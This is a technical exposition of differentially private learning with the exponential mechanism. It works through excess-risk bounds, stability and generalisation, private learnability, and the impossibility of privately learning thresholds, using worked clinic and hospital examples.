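The main step is to show that k^d·I(k) never falls as k grows. Take k′ > k and let s = k/k′, which is less than 1. Shrink the region towards the minimiser h* by the factor s, so that h moves to h* + s(h − h*). Three facts combine:

- The shrunken copy lies inside the region, so integrating over it alone gives at most I(k′).
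- The change of variables multiplies volume by s^d.
- By convexity, the excess at the shrunken point is at most s·u(h), and k′·s = k.

Together they give

I(k′) ≥ s^d · ∫ exp(−k′·s·u(h)) dh = (k/k′)^d · I(k),

and multiplying both sides by (k′)^d shows that k^d·I(k) has not fallen. The logarithm of k^d·I(k) therefore has a derivative of at least zero. That derivative is d/k + I′(k)/I(k), and I′(k)/I(k) is minus the average of u under the mechanism's distribution. Hence

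E[F] − F* ≤ d/k.

For the clinic, this is 2/50 km, or 40 metres, instead of 350. The bound is exact when F is L times the distance from a point and the region is the whole of space, because the expected excess is then d/k, so no better constant is possible without a further assumption. A quadratic F on the whole of space has an expected excess of d/(2k). In physics this is the equipartition theorem, under which each quadratic degree of freedom has an average energy of half the temperature.

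| Patients | Wang and colleagues' lemma | Lipschitz loss only | Lipschitz and convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 km | 2.6 km | 0.4 km |
| 10,000 | 3.3 km | 0.35 km | 0.04 km |
| 100,000 | 0.41 km | 0.045 km | 0.004 km |

The table gives upper bounds on the expected extra distance per patient at ε = 1. All three columns are for the same kind of random draw, although the first uses half the exponent of the others. Most of the difference between columns comes from the proofs.

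The monotone quantity also controls bad luck. The average of exp(k·u/2) under the mechanism's distribution is I(k/2)/I(k), which is at most 2^d. Markov's inequality then gives

P[F ≥ F* + s] ≤ 2^d · e^(−ks/2),

so with probability at least 1 − β the excess is at most (2/k)(d·ln 2 + ln(1/β)). For the clinic at 95% confidence, that is 175 metres. Bassily and colleagues' peeling argument also gives a high-probability bound without the logarithm of n, with larger constants: about 500 metres in the same example.

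Kalai and Vempala proved the d/k bound for linear functions in 2006, before its use in privacy. They were studying simulated annealing, a search method that samples from exp(−F/T) while gradually lowering the temperature T, which is 1/k in this notation. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (2015) extends the bound to convex functions by adding a coordinate y that ranges over all values above F(h). Applying the linear bound to y gives (d + 1)/k. Since y lies 1/k above F(h) on average, subtracting that amount recovers d/k.

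The 2015 paper also covers functions that are only approximately convex. If F is within r of a convex function f, the expected excess of f is at most (d + 1)/k times e^(2rk). At k = 5,000, a deviation of 0.0001 multiplies the bound by e, and a deviation of 0.001 multiplies it by 22,000. Bumps in the loss are therefore harmless only while they are small compared with 1/k. The rate is also used outside learning. *Comparison of Lasserre's measure-based bounds for polynomial optimization* (de Klerk and Laurent, 2017) uses it to show that a different sequence of upper bounds on the minimum of a polynomial converges faster than earlier proofs had shown.

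### Only differences in the loss count

The clinic's value of k relied on every patient living in the region, so that no distance exceeded 100 km. If some patients lived up to 1,000 km away, a sensitivity based on the largest possible loss would be ten times as large, and so would the bound on the excess. But only the differences between a patient's distances to the sites affect the choice. By the triangle inequality, the distances to two sites in the region differ by at most 100 km, wherever the patient lives.

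To use this, fix any model h₀ and subtract its loss l(h₀, z) from the loss on every record z. The subtraction multiplies the weight of every model by the same number, which the normalising constant cancels, so the mechanism draws from exactly the same distribution as before. If the loss is L-Lipschitz for every record, l(h, z) − l(h₀, z) lies between −LD and LD. Replacing one record then changes the average by at most 2LD/n, however large the losses themselves are. With this sensitivity, k = nε/(4LD), and the convex bound becomes

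E[F] − F* ≤ 4LDd/(nε).

For the clinic this bound is 80 metres, wherever the patients live. Subtracting each record's lowest loss in the region, instead of its loss at h₀, halves the bound. The shifted loss lies between 0 and LD, so the sensitivity is LD/n, k is nε/(2LD) and the excess is at most 2LDd/(nε). Bassily and colleagues use this larger exponent, which brings the clinic's bound back to 40 metres.

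*A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* contains the principle behind this. Suppose that F(h, Z) − F(h, Z′) stays within an interval of length r as h varies. Then the logarithm of the ratio between the two output densities stays within an interval of length kr. Both densities integrate to 1, so neither can exceed the other everywhere, and this second interval must contain zero. The logarithm is therefore at most kr in absolute value, and the draw is kr-private. This holds wherever the interval for F(h, Z) − F(h, Z′) lies.

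In this form, the relevant slope is that of the difference between two records' losses. *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (2022) calls the Lipschitz constant of this difference G and states its approximate-privacy results in terms of G instead of L. Under pure privacy, r is at most GD/n, so k = nε/(GD) and the expected excess is at most GDd/(nε). G is never more than 2L, and it can be much smaller when records share part of their loss. For example, with the loss ½‖h − z‖², the term ½‖h‖² is the same for every record and cancels, leaving a difference linear in h. A penalty cancels in the same way. Bassily and colleagues instead include the penalty in each record's loss, and note that this may increase L.

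The region still has to be bounded, because a convex loss that stays between 0 and 1 over all vectors must be constant, and the difference between two convex losses usually grows without limit.

The guarantee can be weak for small medical datasets. LORIS, for example, has 22 coefficients and 964 patients. If the features are scaled so that the logistic loss has L = 1, and the coefficients must lie in a ball of radius 5, so that D = 10, then the bound 2LDd/(nε) is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.046 at ε = 10. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of responding has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee at ε = 1 rules out little. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' private regressions on these patients showed a similar contrast between ε = 1 and ε = 10.

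### Why no private algorithm does much better

For convex Lipschitz losses under pure privacy, the rate LDd/(nε) is the best possible up to a constant factor. Bassily and colleagues prove this with a simple problem. Each record z is a vector of d entries, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. A model h is a vector in the unit ball, and its loss on z is minus the inner product of h and z. The best model points in the direction of the sum of the records.

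Low risk here requires an accurate direction. If the sum of the records has length M, the total excess risk over all n records is at least (M/2)·‖h − h*‖². Suppose a private algorithm always had small excess risk on datasets where M is about the smaller of n and d/ε. Its output would then be close to h*, and multiplying the output by M/n would give an accurate private estimate of the average record. By a packing argument of Hardt and Talwar, every ε-private estimate is off by at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and d/(nε) on some of these datasets, so no such estimate exists.

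So for every ε-private algorithm there is a dataset on which, with probability at least 1/2, the average excess risk is at least a constant times

LD · min(1, d/(nε)).

The bound is capped at LD because no model in the region can be worse than that. The loss in this example is linear, so assuming a smooth loss would not improve the rate. The result also covers any private algorithm, however slow, so more computing time would not help either. Relaxing the guarantee to approximate privacy improves the rate by replacing d with roughly √d.

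In the pure-privacy rate, L has to cover the steepest loss that any possible record could produce, even if such records almost never occur. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) extends the rate by replacing this worst case with a bound on a moment of the slope, a kind of average that allows occasional extreme records. It determines the best possible excess risk on new data up to logarithmic factors.

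The other direction is bilevel optimisation, in which evaluating one model requires solving a second problem first. For example, the outer problem might choose a few tuning parameters, and the inner problem might fit a large model for each choice. *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (Lowy and Liu, 2025) applies the exponential mechanism to the outer problem. When the resulting objective is convex, its expected excess has order d/(nε) times a factor that grows with the inner solution's sensitivity. Here d is the number of outer parameters, and the inner problem's dimension does not appear in the bound. Without convexity, the same rate holds up to logarithmic factors, as the volume bound suggests.

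### What a penalty costs

All these bounds concern F, which includes the penalty. The owner of the data usually cares about the empirical risk R̂ alone. Let ĥ be the model with the lowest empirical risk. Since F* is at most F(ĥ, Z), the empirical risk of any model h satisfies

R̂(h, Z) − R̂(ĥ, Z) ≤ [F(h, Z) − F*] + [gₙ(ĥ) − gₙ(h)].

The first bracket is the excess from the mechanism's randomness. The second is the bias from the penalty, and it is at most the spread of gₙ (its largest value minus its smallest). Wang and colleagues bound the bias by twice the largest absolute value of gₙ, which is at least as large as the spread. They require this bound to go to zero as the dataset grows, so that the algorithm ends up minimising the empirical risk itself.

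In the hospital example the spread was 0.03, and the mechanism's most likely choice under the penalty had an error 0.02 above the best. For a ridge penalty on a ball of radius r around zero, the spread is λr²/2, but the bias is never more than the penalty on ĥ. A ridge penalty therefore adds little bias if the best-fitting model has small coefficients, however large the ball.

A penalty can also reduce the first kind of cost. For a finite list, it is equivalent to a prior π(h) proportional to exp(−k·gₙ(h)). Applying the free-energy argument with π as the base measure and a single model h as the competitor gives, for every h on the list,

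E[R̂] ≤ R̂(h, Z) + (1/k) · ln(1/π(h)).

The bound now depends on which model is best, and it is smaller if the prior favours that model. Suppose the owner of 10,000 records has a million models, gives half of the prior to 100 favoured ones and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. With ε = 1, the expected excess is at most 0.0011 if the best model is among the 100, compared with 0.0028 under an even prior. If the best model is not among them, the bound rises only to 0.0029. The same inequality covers infinite lists, where the ln M bound is useless, as long as the prior probabilities add up to 1.

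## Why it also does well on new data

A hospital that fits a model to past patients wants to use it on future ones. The bounds so far concern only the dataset, and a low empirical risk does not guarantee a low population risk. A lookup table of every record makes no mistakes on the dataset but is useless for anyone not in it. Privacy rules out this kind of memorising. If losses lie in [0, 1], the expected empirical and population risks of any ε-private algorithm differ by at most e^ε − 1, however large or complicated the set of allowed models is.

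### Privacy implies stability

An algorithm is γ-stable if replacing one record in the dataset changes the expected loss of its output on any record z by at most γ. The lookup table is as unstable as possible, because replacing a patient's record can raise the loss on that patient from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues show that every ε-private algorithm is (e^ε − 1)-stable. Let p and p′ be the densities of the released model under neighbouring datasets Z and Z′. For any record z, the change in expected loss is

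E_Z[l(h, z)] − E_Z′[l(h, z)] = ∫ l(h, z)·(p(h) − p′(h)) dν(h).

Since the loss is at most 1 and models with p < p′ contribute nothing positive to the integral, the change is at most the integral of p − p′ over the models with p > p′. On those models, privacy gives p − p′ ≤ (e^ε − 1)·p′, and p′ integrates to at most 1, so the change is at most e^ε − 1. Swapping Z and Z′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

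The constant is loose. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which says nothing about a loss that cannot exceed 1. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) improves it to 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63. Using the privacy inequality on both sides does better still. Let P and P′ be the probabilities, under Z and Z′, that the released model is one with p > p′. Then P ≤ e^ε·P′ and 1 − P′ ≤ e^ε·(1 − P), and together these give

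P − P′ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and never more than ε/2.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues noted in 2008 that privacy implies a form of stability, and *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) treats differential privacy as a kind of stability for randomised algorithms. But stability does not imply privacy. For example, the minimiser of a strongly convex F is stable but not private, because it is a deterministic function of the data.

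### Stability implies generalisation

Suppose the n records are independent draws from one source, and draw a spare record zᵢ′ from the same source for each i. Let Z⁽ⁱ⁾ be the dataset with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′, and write A(Z) for the released model. Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ play interchangeable roles,

E[l(A(Z), zᵢ)] = E[l(A(Z⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

Averaging the left-hand side over i gives the expected empirical risk, which therefore equals the average of the right-hand side. The spare record zᵢ′ is new to A(Z), so the expected population risk is E[l(A(Z), zᵢ′)] for every i. Subtracting gives

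E[R(A(Z))] − E[R̂(A(Z), Z)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[l(A(Z), zᵢ′) − l(A(Z⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

Each term on the right compares the outputs on two neighbouring datasets, tested on the same record. Stability bounds every term by γ, so the gap between the two risks is at most γ. Frank McSherry and Moritz Hardt described this connection between privacy and generalisation in blog posts in early 2014.

The bound holds on average over datasets. For a high-probability guarantee, Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Dwork and co-workers. If ε is below τ/2 and n is at least 12·log(4/β)/τ², the two risks differ by less than τ with probability at least 1 − β. For example, with about 21,000 records and an ε below 0.025, the gap is below 0.05 with at least 95% probability.

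### From the dataset to new data

Let R* be the lowest population risk of any allowed model, and h* a model that reaches it. The expected empirical risk of h* is R*, and the lowest empirical risk on a dataset is never higher than that of h*. So the lowest empirical risk is, on average, at most R*. It follows that

E[R(A(Z))] − R* ≤ (expected excess empirical risk) + (stability).

Wang and colleagues prove in Corollary 9 that if an ε-private algorithm has an expected excess empirical risk of at most ξ(n), its expected excess population risk is at most ξ(n) + e^ε − 1. If ε and ξ(n) both go to zero as n grows, so does the excess population risk. To prove that such an algorithm is accurate on new data, it is therefore enough to prove that it is accurate on the dataset.

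In ordinary, non-private learning, minimising the empirical risk can fail even when a problem is learnable. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. A model is a vector h of length at most 1, and it should locate the centre of a cloud of points from records with missing coordinates. The loss is the distance from h to the point, measured only over the coordinates in the record. Suppose every point is at zero, and each coordinate is missing from each record with probability 1/2.

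With 10 records and more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance that some coordinate is missing from every record is over 63%. A model with the value 1 on that coordinate and 0 elsewhere then fits the data perfectly, but its population risk is 1/2. With infinitely many coordinates, such a model exists almost surely for any number of records. The zero vector fits just as well and has zero population risk, but adding a small convex term to the loss can produce a unique minimiser with a population risk of at least 1/2, even though 0.01 is achievable.

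Adding a ridge penalty solves the problem by making the minimiser stable. If the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz, changing one record moves the minimiser of the penalised objective by only about 4L/(λn). As n grows, λ can shrink slowly enough to preserve stability while the bias disappears. Limiting the length of h does not help, because the right limit depends on where the points are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable algorithm is an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser, one whose excess empirical risk goes to zero as the dataset grows. A private algorithm with a small ε is already stable, so it does not need the separate stability proof required in ordinary learning.

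### Which problems are privately learnable

A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected excess population risk goes to zero at a rate that holds for every data source. It is privately learnable if an ε-private algorithm with finite ε achieves this. Wang and colleagues show in Theorem 7 that a problem is privately learnable exactly when some private algorithm is an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser.

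Corollary 9 proves that such an algorithm is enough if ε goes to zero as n grows. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for any finite ε and use a subsampling lemma to cover a fixed ε. But that lemma assumes a learner that already does well on new data, so it is safest to read the theorem as requiring ε to go to zero.

The converse starts with a private algorithm A that learns the problem and builds an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser from it. The new algorithm runs A on a random subsample of about √n records. Two properties make this work:

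- Privacy improves. A given record enters the subsample with probability of only about 1/√n, so replacing it usually changes nothing. The new privacy level is at most (2/√n)(e^ε − e^(−ε)), which for a million records and ε = 1 is 0.0047.
- Excess empirical risk goes to zero. Treat the dataset Z as a population of n equally likely records. The population risk of a model under this source is its empirical risk on Z. Since A learns from every source, it also learns from this one, with expected excess at most ξ(√n) when given √n independent draws. Independent draws can repeat a record, which a subsample cannot, but √n draws contain no repeat with probability at least 1/2. Ruling out repeats therefore at most doubles the bound, to 2ξ(√n).

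Convergence is slower, so a million records now give the accuracy that a thousand gave before. The result is about which problems are learnable, and a private algorithm can learn a problem well without being an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser.

The converse needs A to learn from every source, including the artificial one made from Z. Wang and colleagues give an example where the converse fails because A only has to learn from continuous sources. Each model is a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, with loss 0 on numbers in the set and 1 on all others. Every model then has a population risk of 1, so always releasing the empty set is optimal and perfectly private. The set of all the observed numbers has an empirical risk of 0, but no private algorithm can approach that risk as n grows. If one did, subsampling and stability would give a model with a population risk near 0, which is impossible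 because every model's population risk is 1.

Privacy makes the proof easier, but Wang and colleagues prove that every privately learnable problem is also learnable without privacy. Some learnable problems, such as finding a cut-off on a continuous scale, are not privately learnable. Wang and colleagues also tried and failed to find a private asymptotic empirical risk minimiser for the missing-coordinates problem.

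### The rate in Theorem 19

Theorem 19 applies Corollary 9 to the exponential mechanism. It assumes losses in [0, 1] and the volume condition A2 with constants K and ρ. The expected excess population risk is then at most

9[log K + (ρ + 2)·log n]/(nε) + 2ε + sup|gₙ|.

Each term comes from a different step:

- The fraction is the excess penalised risk from the mechanism's randomness, given by Lemma 36 in the previous section.
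- 2ε is the stability bound, since e^ε − 1 is at most 2ε when ε ≤ 1.
- sup|gₙ|, the largest absolute value of the penalty, is the cost of minimising F instead of the empirical risk. Wang and colleagues' proof gives twice this amount, as in the previous section, but a single sup|gₙ| is enough if the penalty is never negative.

Increasing ε makes the mechanism less random but weakens the stability bound. The table shows this trade-off for a million records with K = 1, ρ = 10 and no penalty.

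| ε | Randomness term | Stability term | Bound on excess population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.0015 | 2 | 2.0 |

The bound is smallest, at 0.11, when ε is about 0.027. With 100 million records, the best ε falls to about 0.003 and the bound to 0.013. The theorem proves that the excess goes to zero, but it is a poor guide to choosing ε or predicting accuracy. At ε = 1 the bound is vacuous, although a million records are usually plenty for a ten-dimensional problem.

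Much of the looseness comes from the constants. The sharper stability bound of ε/2, the sensitivity 1/n and the previous section's bound on the average excess together give

(2ρ/(nε))·(1 + ln(nε/(2ρ))) + ε/2.

For the same million records, this bound is about 0.018 at its minimum, six times smaller than before. But it still reaches that minimum at a small ε, about 0.016, and it rises to about 0.5 at ε = 1.

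For a fixed ε, the stability term does not shrink as n grows, because the privacy definition limits the effect of each record by the same factor in a dataset of any size. The theorem therefore proves learning only if ε goes to zero as n grows.

The gap between the error on the dataset and the error on new data can also fail to shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose each record holds a patient number and the result of a fair coin toss, and the allowed models are all possible tables that assign heads or tails to every number. The numbers come from such a large range that repeats are rare. At ε = 1, each mistake multiplies a table's probability by e^(−1/2), independently of the others. The released table is therefore wrong about a patient in the dataset with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/2)), or 38%, and about a new patient with probability 50%, however many records there are. For small ε the gap is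 about ε/8, so a bound that covers every set of models must grow in proportion to ε.

### Keeping ε fixed

The table example has a gap because the set of models is rich enough to fit any coin tosses. If the set is limited, a different argument shows that ε can stay constant. It relies on uniform convergence, which means that the empirical risks of all allowed models get close to their population risks at the same time.

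Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use this argument for their private learner, which chooses from M classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical and population errors of one fixed classifier differ by s or more with probability at most 2exp(−2ns²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the M classifiers is therefore at most 2M exp(−2ns²). If it happens to none of them, the released classifier's excess population risk is at most its excess empirical risk plus 2s. Privacy affects only the excess empirical risk, which is of order (ln M)/(nε).

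With a million classifiers, 10,000 records, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, 2s is 0.060 and the excess empirical risk is at most 0.0035. The total is at most 0.064, and nearly all of it is ordinary sampling error. For the same list and number of records, the best bound from Theorem 19 is 0.48, which requires lowering ε to 0.12.

In general, to come within α of the best classifier with probability 1 − β, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues need a number of records of order

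(ln M + ln(1/β)) · max(1/(εα), 1/α²).

When α is smaller than ε, the second expression in the maximum is larger, so privacy does not change the order of the sample size. The 1/α² comes from assuming that every classifier may make mistakes. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) notes that dropping the assumption of a small error adds roughly a factor of 1/α to the generalisation bound. If some classifier on the list is always right, the number of records needed grows only as 1/α, and privacy multiplies it by a factor of order 1/ε.

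The argument extends to infinite classes of classifiers through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. On a finite domain X, a class with VC dimension v produces at most about |X|^v different labellings, so v·ln|X| replaces ln M. For a single cut-off on a measurement stored as a 32-bit number, v is 1 and ln|X| is about 22. If the measurement is continuous, ln|X| is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

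*Improved Bounds for Pure Private Agnostic Learning* (2024) gives separate lower bounds for sampling error and privacy. Up to logarithmic factors, any private learner needs at least v/α² records for sampling error and at least r/(αε) for privacy. Here r is the representation dimension. It is roughly the logarithm of the size of the smallest list of classifiers that can be drawn without looking at the data and still be likely to contain a good approximation to any given classifier in the class.

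The stability argument applies to any set of models, but this generality may matter little for private learning. Wang and colleagues could neither prove that every privately learnable problem has uniform convergence nor find a nontrivial exception, and all their examples use uniform convergence directly or indirectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trivial exception, in which an arbitrarily complex set of models gains one model that has a lower loss than all the others on every record. Always releasing that model is optimal and perfectly private, even if the other models' empirical risks never converge uniformly. Whether private learnability implies uniform convergence is therefore an interesting question only for problems without such a model.

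### What the theorem covers

For a finite list of M models, K = M and ρ = 0. Setting ε = √((ln M + ln n)/n) balances the randomness and stability terms, and the bound then shrinks at the same rate as ε. For a bounded region of d coefficients and a Lipschitz loss, ρ = d and the best ε is of order √(d·log n/n). This second case covers logistic regression, ridge regression and the other cases from the previous section. The loss that counts mistakes is not Lipschitz, so replacing it with the logistic loss can make a problem privately learnable when it wasn't before.

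The dimension d must grow more slowly than n, and strictly speaking so must d·log n. LORIS, with 22 coefficients and 964 patients, is far outside the useful range. Even with K = 1, the theorem bounds its excess risk by 3.5, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound would fall below 1 only with about 17,000 patients. A medical network with 1.5 million parameters would need more than two billion patients. For strongly convex losses, a quadratic penalty gives a much sharper bound on the population risk.

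Sparse models are an exception to the limit on d. In Wang and colleagues' two-step version, the first draw chooses among fewer than d^s sets of s features, so it adds only s·ln d to the bound. Choosing 5 genes out of 20,000 adds about 50, and the second draw works in 5 dimensions. The number of genes can therefore be far larger than the number of patients, as long as a few genes are enough for a good prediction.

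## Learning problems on which the recipe fails

Suppose a hospital wants to find the level of a blood marker, scaled between 0 and 1, above which patients respond to a drug. A model is a threshold h that predicts a response whenever a reading is above h, and the loss counts mistakes. Without privacy, this is one of the easiest problems in learning theory. If some threshold is always right, the hospital can set h just below the lowest reading among responders. With 300 patients, this rule misclassifies at most 1% of new patients with 95% probability, whatever the distribution of readings.

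The rule also reveals one patient's reading. In 2011 Chaudhuri and Hsu proved that no algorithm satisfying pure differential privacy can learn thresholds on a continuous scale for every data distribution.

### The packing argument

Wang and colleagues prove the same result by constructing many datasets, no two of which share an accurate threshold. They take K small disjoint intervals I₁, …, I_K on the scale and a threshold hᵢ in the middle of each. In dataset Zᵢ, all n readings lie in Iᵢ, half from non-responders just below hᵢ and half from responders just above it. The threshold hᵢ makes no mistakes on Zᵢ, while any threshold outside Iᵢ misclassifies half the patients. An algorithm with an expected error of at most 5% on Zᵢ must therefore release a threshold inside Iᵢ with probability at least 0.9.

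Suppose an ε-private algorithm managed this on all K datasets. Z₁ and Zᵢ differ in at most n records, so group privacy gives

Pr[A(Z₁) ∈ Iᵢ] ≥ e^(−εn) · Pr[A(Zᵢ) ∈ Iᵢ] ≥ 0.9·e^(−εn).

The intervals do not overlap, so the probabilities for all of them except I₁ add up to at least 0.9·(K − 1)·e^(−εn). But the algorithm's output falls outside I₁ with probability at most 0.1, so K − 1 can be at most e^(εn)/9. With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.01, about 2,450 intervals are enough for a contradiction. At ε = 1 it takes about 10⁴³³, and a continuous scale can contain that many. So for every n the algorithm fails on some dataset, and by Theorem 7 the problem is not privately learnable. Wang and colleagues' constants differ slightly because they count a threshold outside the interval as wrong about every patient, but the conclusion is the same.

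Real instruments record a limited number of digits. If readings are 32-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion possible thresholds, and the contradiction disappears once εn exceeds about 24. The number of records needed for privacy then depends on the precision of the scale. Feldman and Xiao proved that learning thresholds on d-bit numbers with pure privacy takes a number of records of order d, even if the learner can release a classifier that is not a threshold. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014) notes that a constant number is enough without privacy.

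### How the recipe fails on thresholds

The exponential mechanism fails here because good thresholds can occupy a tiny part of the scale. Take 200 patients and ε = 0.1, so that each mistake multiplies a threshold's weight by e^(−0.05). Suppose all the readings lie in an interval covering 0.1% of the scale, with the 100 responders in its upper half and the 100 non-responders in its lower half. Every threshold outside the interval makes 100 mistakes and has weight e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, but these thresholds make up 99.9% of the scale. Even if no threshold inside the interval made a mistake, the mechanism would release one of them with probability at most 0.13.

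With 400 patients this limit rises to 0.96. But if the readings lay in an interval one millionth wide, the limit would be only 0.02. For any number of patients, a narrow enough interval makes the mechanism fail. In condition A2, ν(H)/ν(S_t) is 1 divided by the share of good thresholds, so no constant K works for every source.

A penalty cannot solve this. Whatever prior the hospital chooses, a million non-overlapping intervals share a total probability of 1, so at least one has a prior probability of no more than one in a million, and the readings may all lie in that interval.

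### Three repairs and their prices

Replacing the threshold with a score a(x − h) and using the smoother hinge loss makes the problem learnable by changing which models count as good. The hinge loss is zero for patients whose score is on the right side by at least 1 and grows linearly for everyone else. If the slope a is at most 10, the loss is Lipschitz and the volume bound applies. But on the interval of width 0.001, no allowed score has an average hinge loss below 0.995, and a score of zero for everyone has a loss of 1. A private learner can therefore come within 0.005 of the best loss and still classify patients no better than chance.

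Chaudhuri and Hsu's own fix keeps the original loss but restricts the data distribution. They assume a reference distribution, known in advance, such that no event is more than c times as likely under the true distribution as under the reference. If the reference is uniform and c is 10, moving a threshold by 0.001 changes its error by at most 0.01. A grid of 500 thresholds, 0.002 apart, therefore contains one whose error is within 0.01 of the best. With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, choosing from this grid adds at most 0.0018 to the empirical error, with 95% probability.

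Even c = 1,000 needs only 50,000 thresholds, and the error added by choosing among them privately grows with the logarithm of that number. If the true data distribution is more concentrated than c allows, the released threshold is still private but may be badly wrong. This could happen when a laboratory test has a detection limit and gives many patients the same reading. Wang and colleagues extend the repair to other problems with uniform convergence, including density estimation and kernel methods.

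Public data can replace the assumption. In semi-private learning, which *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) covers, the learner also has a public sample. Suppose 1,000 people from the same population agree to publish their readings but not their responses. Their readings get no privacy protection, and the hospital can use them as its candidate thresholds. If at least 1% of patients have readings above the best threshold, the chance that no public reading falls among the 1% just above it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. In this model, as in ordinary learning, a class of yes/no classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

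### How short a list can be

The grid and the public readings are both lists of candidates that do not depend on the private records. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer showed in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (2014) that the length of the shortest suitable list determines how many records learning with pure privacy requires.

The list of candidate classifiers may be random. A distribution over lists represents a class if, for every classifier c in the class and every distribution of points, the drawn list has at least a 3/4 chance of containing a classifier that disagrees with c on at most 1/4 of the points. The representation dimension r is the natural logarithm of the longest list's length, minimised over all distributions that represent the class. The learner draws a list and uses the exponential mechanism to choose a classifier from it. If some classifier in the class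 is always right, reaching error α takes on the order of r/(αε) records, up to logarithmic factors.

No private learner does much better, because any private learner can be used to produce such lists. Suppose an ε-private learner releases a good classifier from n real records with probability at least 1/2. By group privacy, it still does so with probability at least e^(−εn)/2 when it runs on n dummy records instead. A list of 2·ln 4·e^(εn) independent runs on the dummy records therefore contains a good classifier with probability at least 3/4. The logarithm of the list's length, εn + 1.02, must be at least r, so n must be at least (r − 1.02)/ε. For this kind of problem, the exponential mechanism is nearly optimal under pure privacy, provided that it samples from the right list.

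The list that works may contain classifiers from outside the class. Suppose one of infinitely many shops has sold contaminated food, and its customers fall ill but nobody else does. Each classifier in the class blames exactly one shop. Beimel and colleagues point out that if an ε-private learner must blame exactly one shop, it cannot succeed on every source.

Random classifiers avoid this problem. Each one flags every shop independently with probability 1/8. It therefore flags the right shop with probability 1/8, and when it does, it has at least a 1/2 chance of being wrong about no more than 1/4 of customers. A list of 22 such classifiers contains a good one with probability above 3/4, so r is at most ln 22, or 3.1, however many shops there are. The released classifier predicts illness reasonably well but does not identify the shop, because it flags about one shop in eight.

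Thresholds have no such short lists. Their representation dimension is of order d on d-bit numbers and infinite on a continuous scale. According to *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (2020), Feldman and Xiao also showed that the representation dimension equals, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed in a communication problem. One person knows the classifier, another knows a point, and both see the same coin tosses. The first person must send enough bits for the second to work out the point's label.

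### Models with infinitely many coefficients

Kernel methods use functions with infinitely many coefficients, and the recipe fails on them because its density is defined relative to ordinary volume, which does not exist in infinitely many dimensions. A ball of radius 1 in such a space contains infinitely many non-overlapping balls of radius 0.35, one on each axis, centred 0.5 from the origin. Ordinary volume would give these smaller balls the same size, so either each has volume zero or the unit ball has infinite volume.

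A Gaussian-process base measure makes the density valid in infinite dimensions, but no ε-private algorithm can learn every convex problem there. Bassily and colleagues' lower bound on the excess risk for convex losses in d dimensions is of order LD·min(1, d/(nε)). An infinite-dimensional ball contains a d-dimensional ball for every d, so we can choose d larger than nε. Then, for every ε-private algorithm, there is a dataset on which its excess risk is of order LD, however large n is.

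Wang and colleagues suggest a finite-dimensional approximation. This can mean keeping only d coefficients or, for some kernel methods, using random Fourier features, which approximate the function by a weighted sum of random waves. The owner can then use ordinary volume, but the approximation adds error. Suppose that dropping all but the first d coefficients raises the lowest empirical risk by at most 1/d, and that the loss is convex with L = 1 on the unit ball. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the bound on the mechanism's expected excess is 4d/10,000. At d = 50, the approximation error and the expected excess are each at most 0.02. Without some such assumption about the best function, no choice of d guarantees a small approximation error.

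### What approximate privacy rescues

Approximate privacy allows more problems to be learned privately, but how many depends on δ. If δ may shrink more slowly than 1/n, every learnable problem can be learned privately. Wang and colleagues show this by running an ordinary learner on a random fraction δ of the records. Replacing a record can affect the output only if that record is sampled, which happens with probability δ, so the method is (0, δ)-private. With a million records and δ = 0.001, however, it uses 1,000 people's records with no protection.

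If δ is extremely small, the packing argument still works. Group privacy over n records adds a slack of up to n·δ·e^((n−1)ε), which is harmless only if δ is below roughly e^(−εn)/n. Wang and colleagues left open the range between these two extremes.

Later work determined which classes of yes/no classifiers are privately learnable when δ shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, which is the usual requirement. *A Unified Characterization of Private Learnability via Graph Theory* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition of approximate private learnability. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that a class is learnable in this sense only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020.

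The Littlestone dimension of a class of classifiers is the depth of the largest complete binary tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some classifier in the class. Each node of the tree holds a point, its two branches stand for the labels 0 and 1, and a classifier matches a path if it gives exactly the labels on that path. An adversary can use the tree to force a mistake at every level by asking about the point at the current node and declaring the learner's prediction wrong.

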